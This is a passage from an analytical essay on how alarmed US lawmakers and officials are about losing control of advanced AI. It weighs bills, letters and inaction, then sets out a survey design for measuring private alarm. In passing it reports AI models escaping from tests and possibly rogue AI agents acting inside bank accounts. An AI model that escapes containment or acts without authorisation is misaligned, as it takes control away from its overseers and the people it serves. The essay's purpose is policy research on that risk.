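These dismissals are probably sincere, but they are weak evidence of what other Pentagon officials think. An official who agreed with Coxon could hardly have told a reporter so without contradicting the department's own strategy. A researcher would therefore expect to hear public rejections whether nobody in the Pentagon shared Coxon's fear or a third of its officials did.

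### What the intelligence agencies had not been asked

In late September, Ro Khanna asked Clayton for two formal intelligence assessments. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) describes what he wanted to know:

- how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system
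- how well Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks, including AI systems that don't share human goals

The request suggests that Khanna had not seen a satisfactory answer to either question, though answers may have existed. There may have been a classified assessment that he hadn't read, or he may have wanted a formal one to use in arguing for a treaty.

The second question is ordinary intelligence work, and Trump's June memorandum had already told the Director of National Intelligence to study foreign policies on AI. The first is much less usual, because intelligence agencies mostly look abroad and the models that had escaped from tests that summer belonged to American companies. An assessment of foreign threats can leave out a danger from an American company because domestic risks are someone else's responsibility, even if the analysts are very worried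 about it. This is a good reason not to treat the single sentence on control in Gabbard's statement as evidence that the agencies cared little.

By September, the public record contained no official estimate of how likely a loss of control was, and no official account of what the government would do about one. A detailed answer to Khanna, if it included probabilities and recorded dissents, would be the closest thing available to the intelligence community's opinion on the subject, though it would not show how many officials are alarmed.

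Khanna is among the members who are clearly concerned about humans losing control of AI. He also wrote to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which had ignored his earlier request to join a slowdown. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he told them. Letters take little effort, and as a member of the minority he couldn't force anyone to reply. But proposing a joint slowdown with China was a risk for him, because his committee exists to help the US compete with China.

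### Letters, reports and committee language

On 1 September, the House intelligence committee warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other emerging technologies could lead to a disaster like 9/11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). That is a grave comparison for an intelligence committee to make, but the warning covered several technologies, and the report, like many congressional documents, does not require any member to vote for a law or a budget.

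On 17 November, the signatories of a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged Clayton's task force to organise a national defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Most of their examples are about misuse or China. One is harder to classify, because banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent the agent or it was a "rogue actor". The signatories wanted the task force, rather than themselves, to act quickly.

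The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 language on nuclear launch is a weak signal of alarm about AI. A committee vote normally means more than a letter, because it puts members on record and takes up time that other bills could have used, but this vote supported existing practice. Retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's Philip Reiner write in the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that launch decisions have stayed "walled off from AI as a matter of policy". Almost everyone in that survey also wanted to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons, so senators took little political risk in voting for it.

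The clearest funding plan in these documents is Hegseth's, which was to use money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large budget law that Congress passed in 2025, to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Trump's instruction to prioritise research on controllable AI depends, like everything else in his memorandum, on Congress providing the money. Comparing what Congress spends on military adoption with what it spends on this research would give better evidence of its priorities than any of the letters.

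### The bills and their backers

Several groups of members were working on more ambitious efforts by the end of 2026. The table counts only the members named as leading each one, so the true number of backers may be higher.

| Proposal | What it would do | Named leaders | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator has set rules | 2 (Sanders, Casar) | Announced in September as forthcoming |
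| Kill switch bill | Make developers build in a way for people to shut AI down | 2 (Lieu, Moran) | Introduced by July |
| FRONTIER Act | Create a federal regulator, without binding federal safety standards | 1 (Trahan) | Revised; not law in December |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | 1 (Schiff) | Not law in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable | Unnamed, including one Republican | Discussion draft in December |
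| Bipartisan safety bill | Set "commonsense guardrails" | 3 (Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune) | In negotiation in September |
| Select committee on AI | Investigate, with power to issue subpoenas | 3 (Foster, Lieu, Gallego) | Under discussion |

Counting Ted Lieu only once, this makes 11 members (seven Democrats, three Republicans and Sanders), or 2 percent of Congress. In November, Amram counted 30 percent of the incoming Congress as having taken catastrophic risk seriously in public. Some of the difference is inevitable, since a bill needs only one or two leaders and others can support it later. But it gives an idea of how much the count shrinks when the test is drafting a law instead of making a statement.

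The most drastic proposal came from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, sets out a new cabinet-level agency, up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They announced the proposal on 3 September, five days before Coxon's warning, so they weren't reacting to it.

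Their bill is excellent evidence that they fear losing control of AI, but weaker evidence of what they would give up to prevent it. It had almost no chance of passing a Republican Congress, so neither man had to negotiate over it or face the consequences of its becoming law.

The bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune discussed was probably much milder, but Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority and largely decides what the Senate votes on. Even an hour of his attention is stronger evidence of priorities than a fiery press release from a backbencher. LaCasse relays a report by the news site Semafor in which people familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive and that the bill was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterms. The second claim deserves some scepticism, because people involved in a negotiation tend to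 describe their own bill this way.

The proposals listed in the table as the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts are the strongest of the later group. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which reflects concerns well beyond hacking. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Someone who expected a catastrophe within two years would want to move faster, unless they thought a new regulator couldn't hire enough experts sooner.

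The select committee would not regulate anything, but creating it would take some power over AI policy away from members of existing committees. Most of Solender's sources still thought the idea had wide support. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, by the think tank Center for American Progress, calls for a version that would include both chambers, because of the danger that AI will automate AI research.

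### What inaction means

After Coxon's warning, the House had four working days left before the election, followed by a six-week recess. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. Solender found no sign that the leadership saw the wider danger as urgent.

There is a decent case that Congress was not really alarmed about advanced AI. Congress can move very fast when its leaders want it to. It authorised the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed the Patriot Act within seven weeks. If most members had believed that AI would soon cause something comparable, they could have cancelled the recess to work on legislation.

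Industry lobbying, the usual excuse for the lack of a safety law, also looks like a weaker explanation than it once did. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass one, LaCasse reports. Greg Landsman, a House Democrat, called the problem "so straightforward", since even the industry wanted regulation. If he was right, the simplest explanation is that too few of his colleagues cared.

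But Landsman was probably wrong about how straightforward it is. At least four other explanations for inaction would apply even if most members were frightened.

First, leaders control the agenda. In the House, a majority of 218 members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes by signing a discharge petition, but only after the bill has been in committee for 30 days on which the House meets. Four such days remained before the election, so no bill introduced in September could have qualified in time. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 55 senators who were alarmed about AI could still fail to pass a bill.

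Disputes over jurisdiction slow legislation further. AI concerns the committees for commerce, defence, intelligence, homeland security and the judiciary. A chair who is worried about AI may still prefer no bill this year to one that gives the subject to a rival committee.

Lobbying is also a plausible explanation, despite OpenAI's email. A company can sincerely want a law and still oppose every version that would cost it much, and the companies don't all want the same thing. Members of Congress who hear one lobbyist ask for regulation and several others object to the form it would take may decide to wait.

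Disagreement about remedies may be the main reason that alarm doesn't lead to legislation. Suppose that 250 of the 435 House members are alarmed, and that 100 of them want a pause, 90 want the government to license advanced models and 60 want to make companies liable for damage. A majority wants to act, but no proposal has close to the 218 votes needed. Bargaining could solve this, since many supporters of a pause would presumably accept licensing as a second choice, but it would take time.

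Aides seem to have understood since at least 2023 that concern about AI may not produce a law. That year, far more of them told the Canvass that an AI law mattered to their member than expected one to pass. Reiner and Shanahan describe a similar "gap between judgment and action" among national-security practitioners, whose judgment about AI has not been enough to "galvanize progress" in their institutions. But their evidence comes from people who already worked on AI, and the gap would look smaller if the evidence included the many officials who have made no judgment.

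The lack of a major AI law between Coxon's warning and early December is only weak evidence that few members of Congress were alarmed, because Congress rarely passes a major law in three months. Suppose the chance of such a law was 10 percent if most members were alarmed and 1 percent if few were. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would be low. The chance of no law was then 90 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that few members were alarmed at 52 percent instead of 50.

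If Congress had passed a law, that would have been strong evidence of alarm, and the same person should have become 91 percent confident that most members were alarmed. Three months of inaction is almost no evidence that they weren't.

Many Democrats told reporters in September that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won the midterms, which they did in November. A new Congress has far more than four days to work with, and Democrats who control a chamber can't blame Johnson for its agenda. If they hold no votes on advanced AI by the end of 2027, low concern will be a much better explanation than it was in 2026.

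## How a better study could be designed

Laws and speeches are poor guides to what most officials think about AI, so a better study would have to ask officials directly. It would choose a few hundred at random, keep contacting them for weeks if they didn't reply, ask them to rank AI against other dangers, and question them again months later. Researchers have already used most of these methods with politicians or their aides. The hardest part would be getting the chosen officials to reply.

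### Whom to ask

The closest model is the survey behind *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, by Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes. In July 2016 they used a commercial database, Leadership Directories, to list the chief of staff and legislative director in every House and Senate office. They emailed these aides three times in August, and 101 people from 91 offices replied, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Democratic offices employed 43 percent of these aides but supplied 54 percent of the replies.

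A study of alarm about AI should also cover committee staff. A simple random sample of 372 from about 12,000 aides would include only about five of the 150 specialists who work for the three defence and intelligence committees counted earlier. The usual solution is to stratify the sample by dividing the directory by party, chamber and committee and drawing names at random within each part. If 108 of the 150 specialists and 372 of the other aides answered, each specialist respondent would represent 1.4 people and each other respondent about 32. Weighting the answers by those numbers gives a fair total for all aides, and the sample still has enough specialists to describe separately.

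Nobody publishes a similar directory of the executive branch officials who matter for AI policy. Researchers who study powerful people usually pick the most influential organisations, then the posts that control them, then the people in those posts, as López (2022) explains in *The effect of sampling mode on response rate and bias in elite surveys*. For the Pentagon, the list might include every deputy assistant secretary, so Karen Doyle, the hypothetical official alarmed only about the race with China, would be on it. This wouldn't work for intelligence analysts, because their names are often secret and only their own agencies could draw a random sample of them.

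LinkedIn is another way to reach officials. *Experts Wanted!* (Clark, Morse and Pratt, 2025) describes using it to recruit employees of the Defense and State departments, and reports that appeals to people's expertise increased engagement. But LinkedIn users choose whether to have a profile and whether to click, so LinkedIn is better for recruiting officials for an experiment than for estimating what share of them are alarmed.

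Random sampling can work on powerful people, although many researchers believe they have to be approached through contacts. López compared 282 samples of politicians, business leaders and other elites, and found that the random samples had an average response rate of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for the rest. Most of that gap disappeared after López accounted for other differences between the studies, such as whether interviewers met people in person, but random sampling never came out worse. Random samples can still get few replies, especially by mail. Only two in the data used mailed questionnaires, and the response rates were 16 percent among American business leaders and 7 percent among very rich Americans.

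### How many answers are enough

Suppose a researcher wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The number of replies needed is:

- *n* = *n*₀ ÷ (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) ÷ *N*), where *n*₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

*N* is the number of people in the group, and *n*₀ is the number of replies needed for an extremely large group if opinion were evenly split, the case that requires the most replies. The rest of the formula lowers the number for small groups, because each reply noticeably reduces the number of people whose views are still unknown.

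| Group | People | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional aides | 12,000 | 372 |
| Voting members of Congress | 535 | 224 |
| Aides to three defence and intelligence committees | 150 | 108 |

This arithmetic assumes that everyone chosen replies. *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (Selin and Brant, 2018) reports on a survey sent to more than 12,000 aides, of whom 525 replied, a response rate of just over 4 percent. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for 525 replies. But if 60 percent of those 525 had said they were alarmed about AI, the share among all 12,000 could have been anywhere from 3 to 98 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

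Now suppose a researcher picks only 400 aides at random and keeps calling until 240 of them answer. If 60 percent of those are alarmed, the share among the 400 must be between 36 and 76 percent, and sampling error adds about 5 points at each end. This range is still wide, but it is much narrower than the first one and takes fewer than half as many replies. So money for a survey of officials is better spent on persuading the people already chosen to answer than on emailing more people.

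Sending more emails would not remove the bias either. If 30 percent of aides are alarmed about AI, and alarmed aides are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about it, 46 percent of respondents will be alarmed. With 372 replies, the margin of error would be about 5 points, but the estimate would be 16 points too high.

Following up by phone can raise response rates a great deal. Morgan, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator*, had to collect basic facts such as race and gender from New Jersey's 120 state legislators. The form took under five minutes, and 109 legislators had voted for the law that required it, but two rounds of emails got replies from only 24 percent. The researchers then called chiefs of staff and other aides, who confirmed that legislators seldom opened their official email, and the response rate reached 55 percent. Women were 34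 percent of the legislature but 44 percent of those who replied. Weighting can correct for gender because the number of women in the legislature is known, but it can't correct directly for alarm about AI, because the number of alarmed legislators is what the survey is meant to measure.

In 1959 the political scientist James Robinson chose 100 congressional offices at random and sent three graduate students to Washington. They interviewed 45 members within a week, and 90 had taken part by the end of the term. López, who describes the study, suspects that repeating it may be virtually impossible now. A modern survey would need responses from 42 percent of all members to reach the 224 in the table, so it would probably have to accept a larger margin of error.

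Three precautions would reduce the damage from refusals:

- The invitation should describe a survey on threats to national security, which would be true, and not mention AI. People who find AI boring would then have no special reason to ignore it.
- Interviewers should ring a random 50 of the people who refused and ask them only the most important question. If 40 percent of respondents but 15 percent of these refusers put an AI danger among their top threats, the main result is too high.
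- The researcher should compare the public records of the offices that replied with those of the offices that didn't. If members who have spoken about AI risk are much more common in the first group, the survey has probably over-represented alarm.

Members should answer in person or by phone. López points out that researchers can't control who fills in a mailed form, and the same is true of an online form. An aide's answers can also be useful, as long as the researcher knows they came from an aide.

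### What to ask

The most important question would make people choose between AI and other dangers, which the surveys described earlier did not do in their published results. It could read:

> Which three of these are the greatest threats to the United States over the next ten years? Please choose exactly three.
>
> - A war with China
> - A nuclear war with Russia
> - Terrorist attacks
> - A new pandemic
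> - Political violence inside the United States
> - Climate change
> - Hostile states, criminals or terrorists using AI to do serious harm
> - China overtaking the United States in AI
> - AI systems acting outside human control, with catastrophic results

Each respondent would see the list of dangers in a different random order, so that none would be chosen more often because it was near the top, as may have happened in IST's survey. Doyle would choose a war with China and losing the AI race, so her answers would not be mistaken for fear of superintelligence.

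Because a third of the dangers on the list are about AI, a person who chose at random would pick at least one of them 76 percent of the time, but would pick any given danger only 33 percent of the time. A finding that three-quarters of aides rank AI among the top threats could therefore reflect chance alone. The researcher should report the three AI dangers separately and compare each with the 33 percent expected by chance.

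The options also overlap. Someone who worries that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could reasonably choose terrorism, a pandemic or misuse of AI. Before the survey begins, a dozen former aides should talk through their choices so that the researcher can reword whatever confuses them.

A ranking can't show whether people are terrified of the danger they rank third or barely worried about it. In their experiment on threats from foreign countries, Clark and colleagues addressed this by asking respondents to pick the more threatening of two countries and then rate each from 0 to 100. The same ratings would work for the nine dangers here.

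The next item is about timing:

> How likely is it that an AI system will cause at least 10,000 deaths in a way that its developers did not intend and could not stop? Please give a percentage for the period up to the end of 2030, and another for the period up to the end of 2040.

Specifying the deaths avoids the confusion over what "outside human control" meant in IST's survey. Asking about both 2030 and 2040 distinguishes someone who answers 20 and 25 percent, and should want action now, from someone who answers 1 and 25 percent, and may think action can wait. Anyone who gives a lower figure for 2040 than for 2030 has misunderstood the question.

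The last item would ask what people would give up:

> Would you support a law that slowed US development of more capable AI if it shortened the US lead over China by [one month / six months / two years]?

Each person would see only one of the three delays, chosen at random. If 70 percent support the law with a one-month delay and 60 percent still do with a two-year delay, most supporters are willing to accept a long delay. If support drops to 15 percent at two years, most are not. This question suits the loss-of-control concern but would make Doyle look unalarmed, so everyone should also divide an imaginary $10 billion among the nine dangers. Dividing imaginary money requires no real sacrifice, which is one reason to check the answers against what offices do.

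Aides should first answer every question for themselves, and then say separately what they think their member of Congress would choose, with "I don't know" as an option. In offices where the member also takes part, the researcher could check how often the aide's prediction matched the member's answer.

### Getting honest answers

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people distort their answers only if they have someone in mind, think that person could find out what they said, think that person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. A Pentagon official with a sceptical boss may therefore understate alarm, and a Democratic aide with worried colleagues may overstate it.

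The simplest remedy is to make it hard for anyone to find out how a particular official answered. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) reports that powerful people were more willing to take part in research when they were assured of anonymity and knew that an ethics board had approved the study. Some congressional offices forbid staff to answer surveys, but aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that they had made an exception for their survey because it was academic and confidential. Careful wording can also help. Clark and colleagues asked people to advise an imaginary administration five years in the future, which might let a serving official express a fear without seeming to criticise the current president.

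A list experiment goes further, because even the researcher can't tell what most individuals think. It works like this:

1. The researcher divides the respondents into two halves at random.
2. One half sees *n* harmless statements, usually three or four, and says how many they agree with, but not which ones.
3. The other half sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe within ten years."
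4. The researcher subtracts the first half's average from the second half's. Chance decided who was in each half, so the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages, and the difference estimates the share who agree with the sensitive one.

If the first half agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, the estimate is 40 percent.

The price of this privacy is precision. With 300 aides and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements people agree with, the margin of error is:

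- 1.96 × √(1 ÷ 150 + 1 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.23, or 23 percentage points

So the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 63 percent. A direct question to the same 300 aides would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The list experiment is much less precise because only half the aides see the sensitive statement, and differences in the aides' opinions of the harmless statements add noise. Using typical figures from past studies, Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment's estimate is about 14 times more variable than a direct question's.

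Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment to estimate that about 45 percent of senior aides had changed their mind about legislation after a group gave money to their member. The experiment had only 101 respondents. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error was about 39 points, so the result is decent evidence that this happens but a very imprecise estimate of how often.

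The value of a list experiment depends on how much people would distort their answers to a direct question. Blair and colleagues compared three decades of list experiments with direct questions and concluded that the distortion is typically less than 10 percentage points. According to the *Errata* to their article, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the distortion exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. The same formula gives about 10 points for 300 respondents, so a survey of 300 aides should normally use direct questions.

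The case for a list experiment is stronger in the executive branch. In studies of authoritarian countries where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for the regime, respondents overstated it by about 14 points on average. An American official whose president calls the danger a hoax faces the same kind of pressure, though much milder.

A researcher who does use a list experiment can make it more precise with a double list design, in which everyone sees two lists and the sensitive statement appears in one of them. This roughly halves the variance and would cut the margin of error from 23 points to about 16. Choosing harmless statements that oppose each other also helps. If one calls for a budget every two years and another for keeping the yearly budget, nearly everyone will agree with exactly one, so the pair adds very little noise. The pair also makes it unlikely that someone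 will agree with every statement on the list, which would reveal their answer to the sensitive one.

Even with these improvements, the study could not compare the parties. Blair and colleagues show that a standard list experiment with 2,000 respondents can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is larger than about 20 percentage points.

### Asking the same people again

Two surveys can show that opinion changed but not why. Hatz and colleagues questioned local officials once before ChatGPT's release and once after it. Suppose four surveys find that 20, 28, 36 and 44 percent of officials are alarmed, and a frightening new model appears between the second and third. Alarm rose by 8 points each time, so the model may have made no difference, but the middle two surveys alone would make it seem to have had an effect. A study therefore needs at least two surveys before a shock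 like this and two after it. Nobody can schedule a shock, so the surveys should be run at regular intervals, perhaps every four months from the start of the new Congress in January 2027.

Surveying the same people again makes the change easier to measure. With 300 aides in one wave and a different 300 in the next, the margin of error on the change is about 8 points. If the same 300 answer twice, and 45 become alarmed while 15 stop being alarmed, the rise is 10 points with a margin of about 5. The researcher also learns that 60 people changed their minds, which separate samples would not show, and can ask them why.

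Surveying the same people repeatedly is difficult in Congress. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019, reports "stunning levels of turnover". Senior aides are a safer choice, since those surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had worked in Congress for nine years on average and for their current member for about five. When someone does leave, the researcher should keep surveying them and also recruit their replacement. Otherwise, staff turnover could be mistaken for people changing their views.

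Being asked about AI three times a year may also make people think about it more, so each wave should include some newly chosen people. If 40 percent of repeat respondents but only 30 percent of new ones are alarmed, the survey itself may have caused part of the difference.

### Comparing answers with words and deeds

A survey is much more useful if the researcher can compare each office's private answers with its scored public statements and its record of bills, votes and hearings. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues similarly matched aides' answers to campaign contributions. In the table, "alarmed in private" refers to the member's own confidential answers, or to an aide's account of the member's views if the member won't take part.

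| In private | In public | Acts on AI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Alarmed | Yes | Alarm in the full sense |
| Alarmed | Alarmed | No | Blocked by leaders, or unwilling to pay the cost |
| Alarmed | Silent | No | Afraid to speak, or never had an occasion |
| Alarmed | Silent | Yes | Prefers to work quietly |
| Not alarmed | Alarmed | No | Saying what voters want to hear |
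| Not alarmed | Alarmed or silent | Yes | Party loyalty, or another reason to like the bill |
| Not alarmed | Silent | No | Not alarmed |

A better study would ask members of Congress how many of their colleagues they think are worried about advanced AI. This question, the test for pluralistic ignorance, would help distinguish members who are afraid to speak from those who have had no occasion to. An alarmed member who has been blocked from acting should be able to name the bill they tried to advance.

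If most offices fell into the third row, advocates who say Congress is secretly terrified would be right. If most outspoken offices fell into the fifth row, counts of alarming statements would be nearly useless. Nobody knows how common either pattern is.

The comparison could also correct the count for all of Congress. Suppose that 200 offices answer, and half of them belong to members who have publicly taken catastrophic risk seriously. If 60 of those 100 members and 20 of the other 100 are privately alarmed, the share in the survey is 40 percent. But Amram found only 162 outspoken members in the incoming Congress, which leaves 373 others. Applying the rates of 60 and 20 percent to those two groups gives about 172 alarmed members, or 32 percent. This still assumes that members who didn't answer resemble those with a similar public record who did, but that is a weaker assumption than treating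 all members as alike.

### Sponsors, secrecy and cost

Respondents may guess which answer a survey's sponsor wants. IST's survey received money from a group that campaigns on AI risk, and a survey by an AI company would raise the opposite suspicion. It would be better to conduct the survey under a university's name. Morgan and colleagues relied on the name of Rutgers University to persuade staff that their calls were legitimate. A funder that wants AI development to slow down and one that doesn't could jointly pay for the survey, and both could approve the questions before anyone answers them. Blair and colleagues found that participants in one large African survey had very different ideas about who was behind it, so the last question should be who the respondent thinks paid for the survey.

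Matching answers to public records makes it harder to keep respondents anonymous. A committee may have only one Republican woman, so a file that lists party, gender and committee could identify her even without her name. One organisation should hold the names and do the matching, and a separate one should analyse the answers, labelled with codes instead of names. They could publish individual answers without the matched records, release matched results only for groups of at least ten, and run other researchers' calculations on the unpublished matched data. Serving defence officials may need their department's permission to take part. If the department chose who could answer, the sample would no longer be random.

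The main expense is labour. If interviewers contact each of 400 aides six times, at 15 minutes per contact, and spend half an hour interviewing each of the 240 who agree, a wave takes 720 hours. That is about 18 weeks of full-time work for one person, or more than a year for three waves, not counting interviews with members of Congress or the scoring of speeches. A researcher with less money could start by paying to add the ranking question to an existing poll of aides. The poll would still use a convenience sample, but it would provide the first published figure for how its respondents rank losing control of AI against a war with China.
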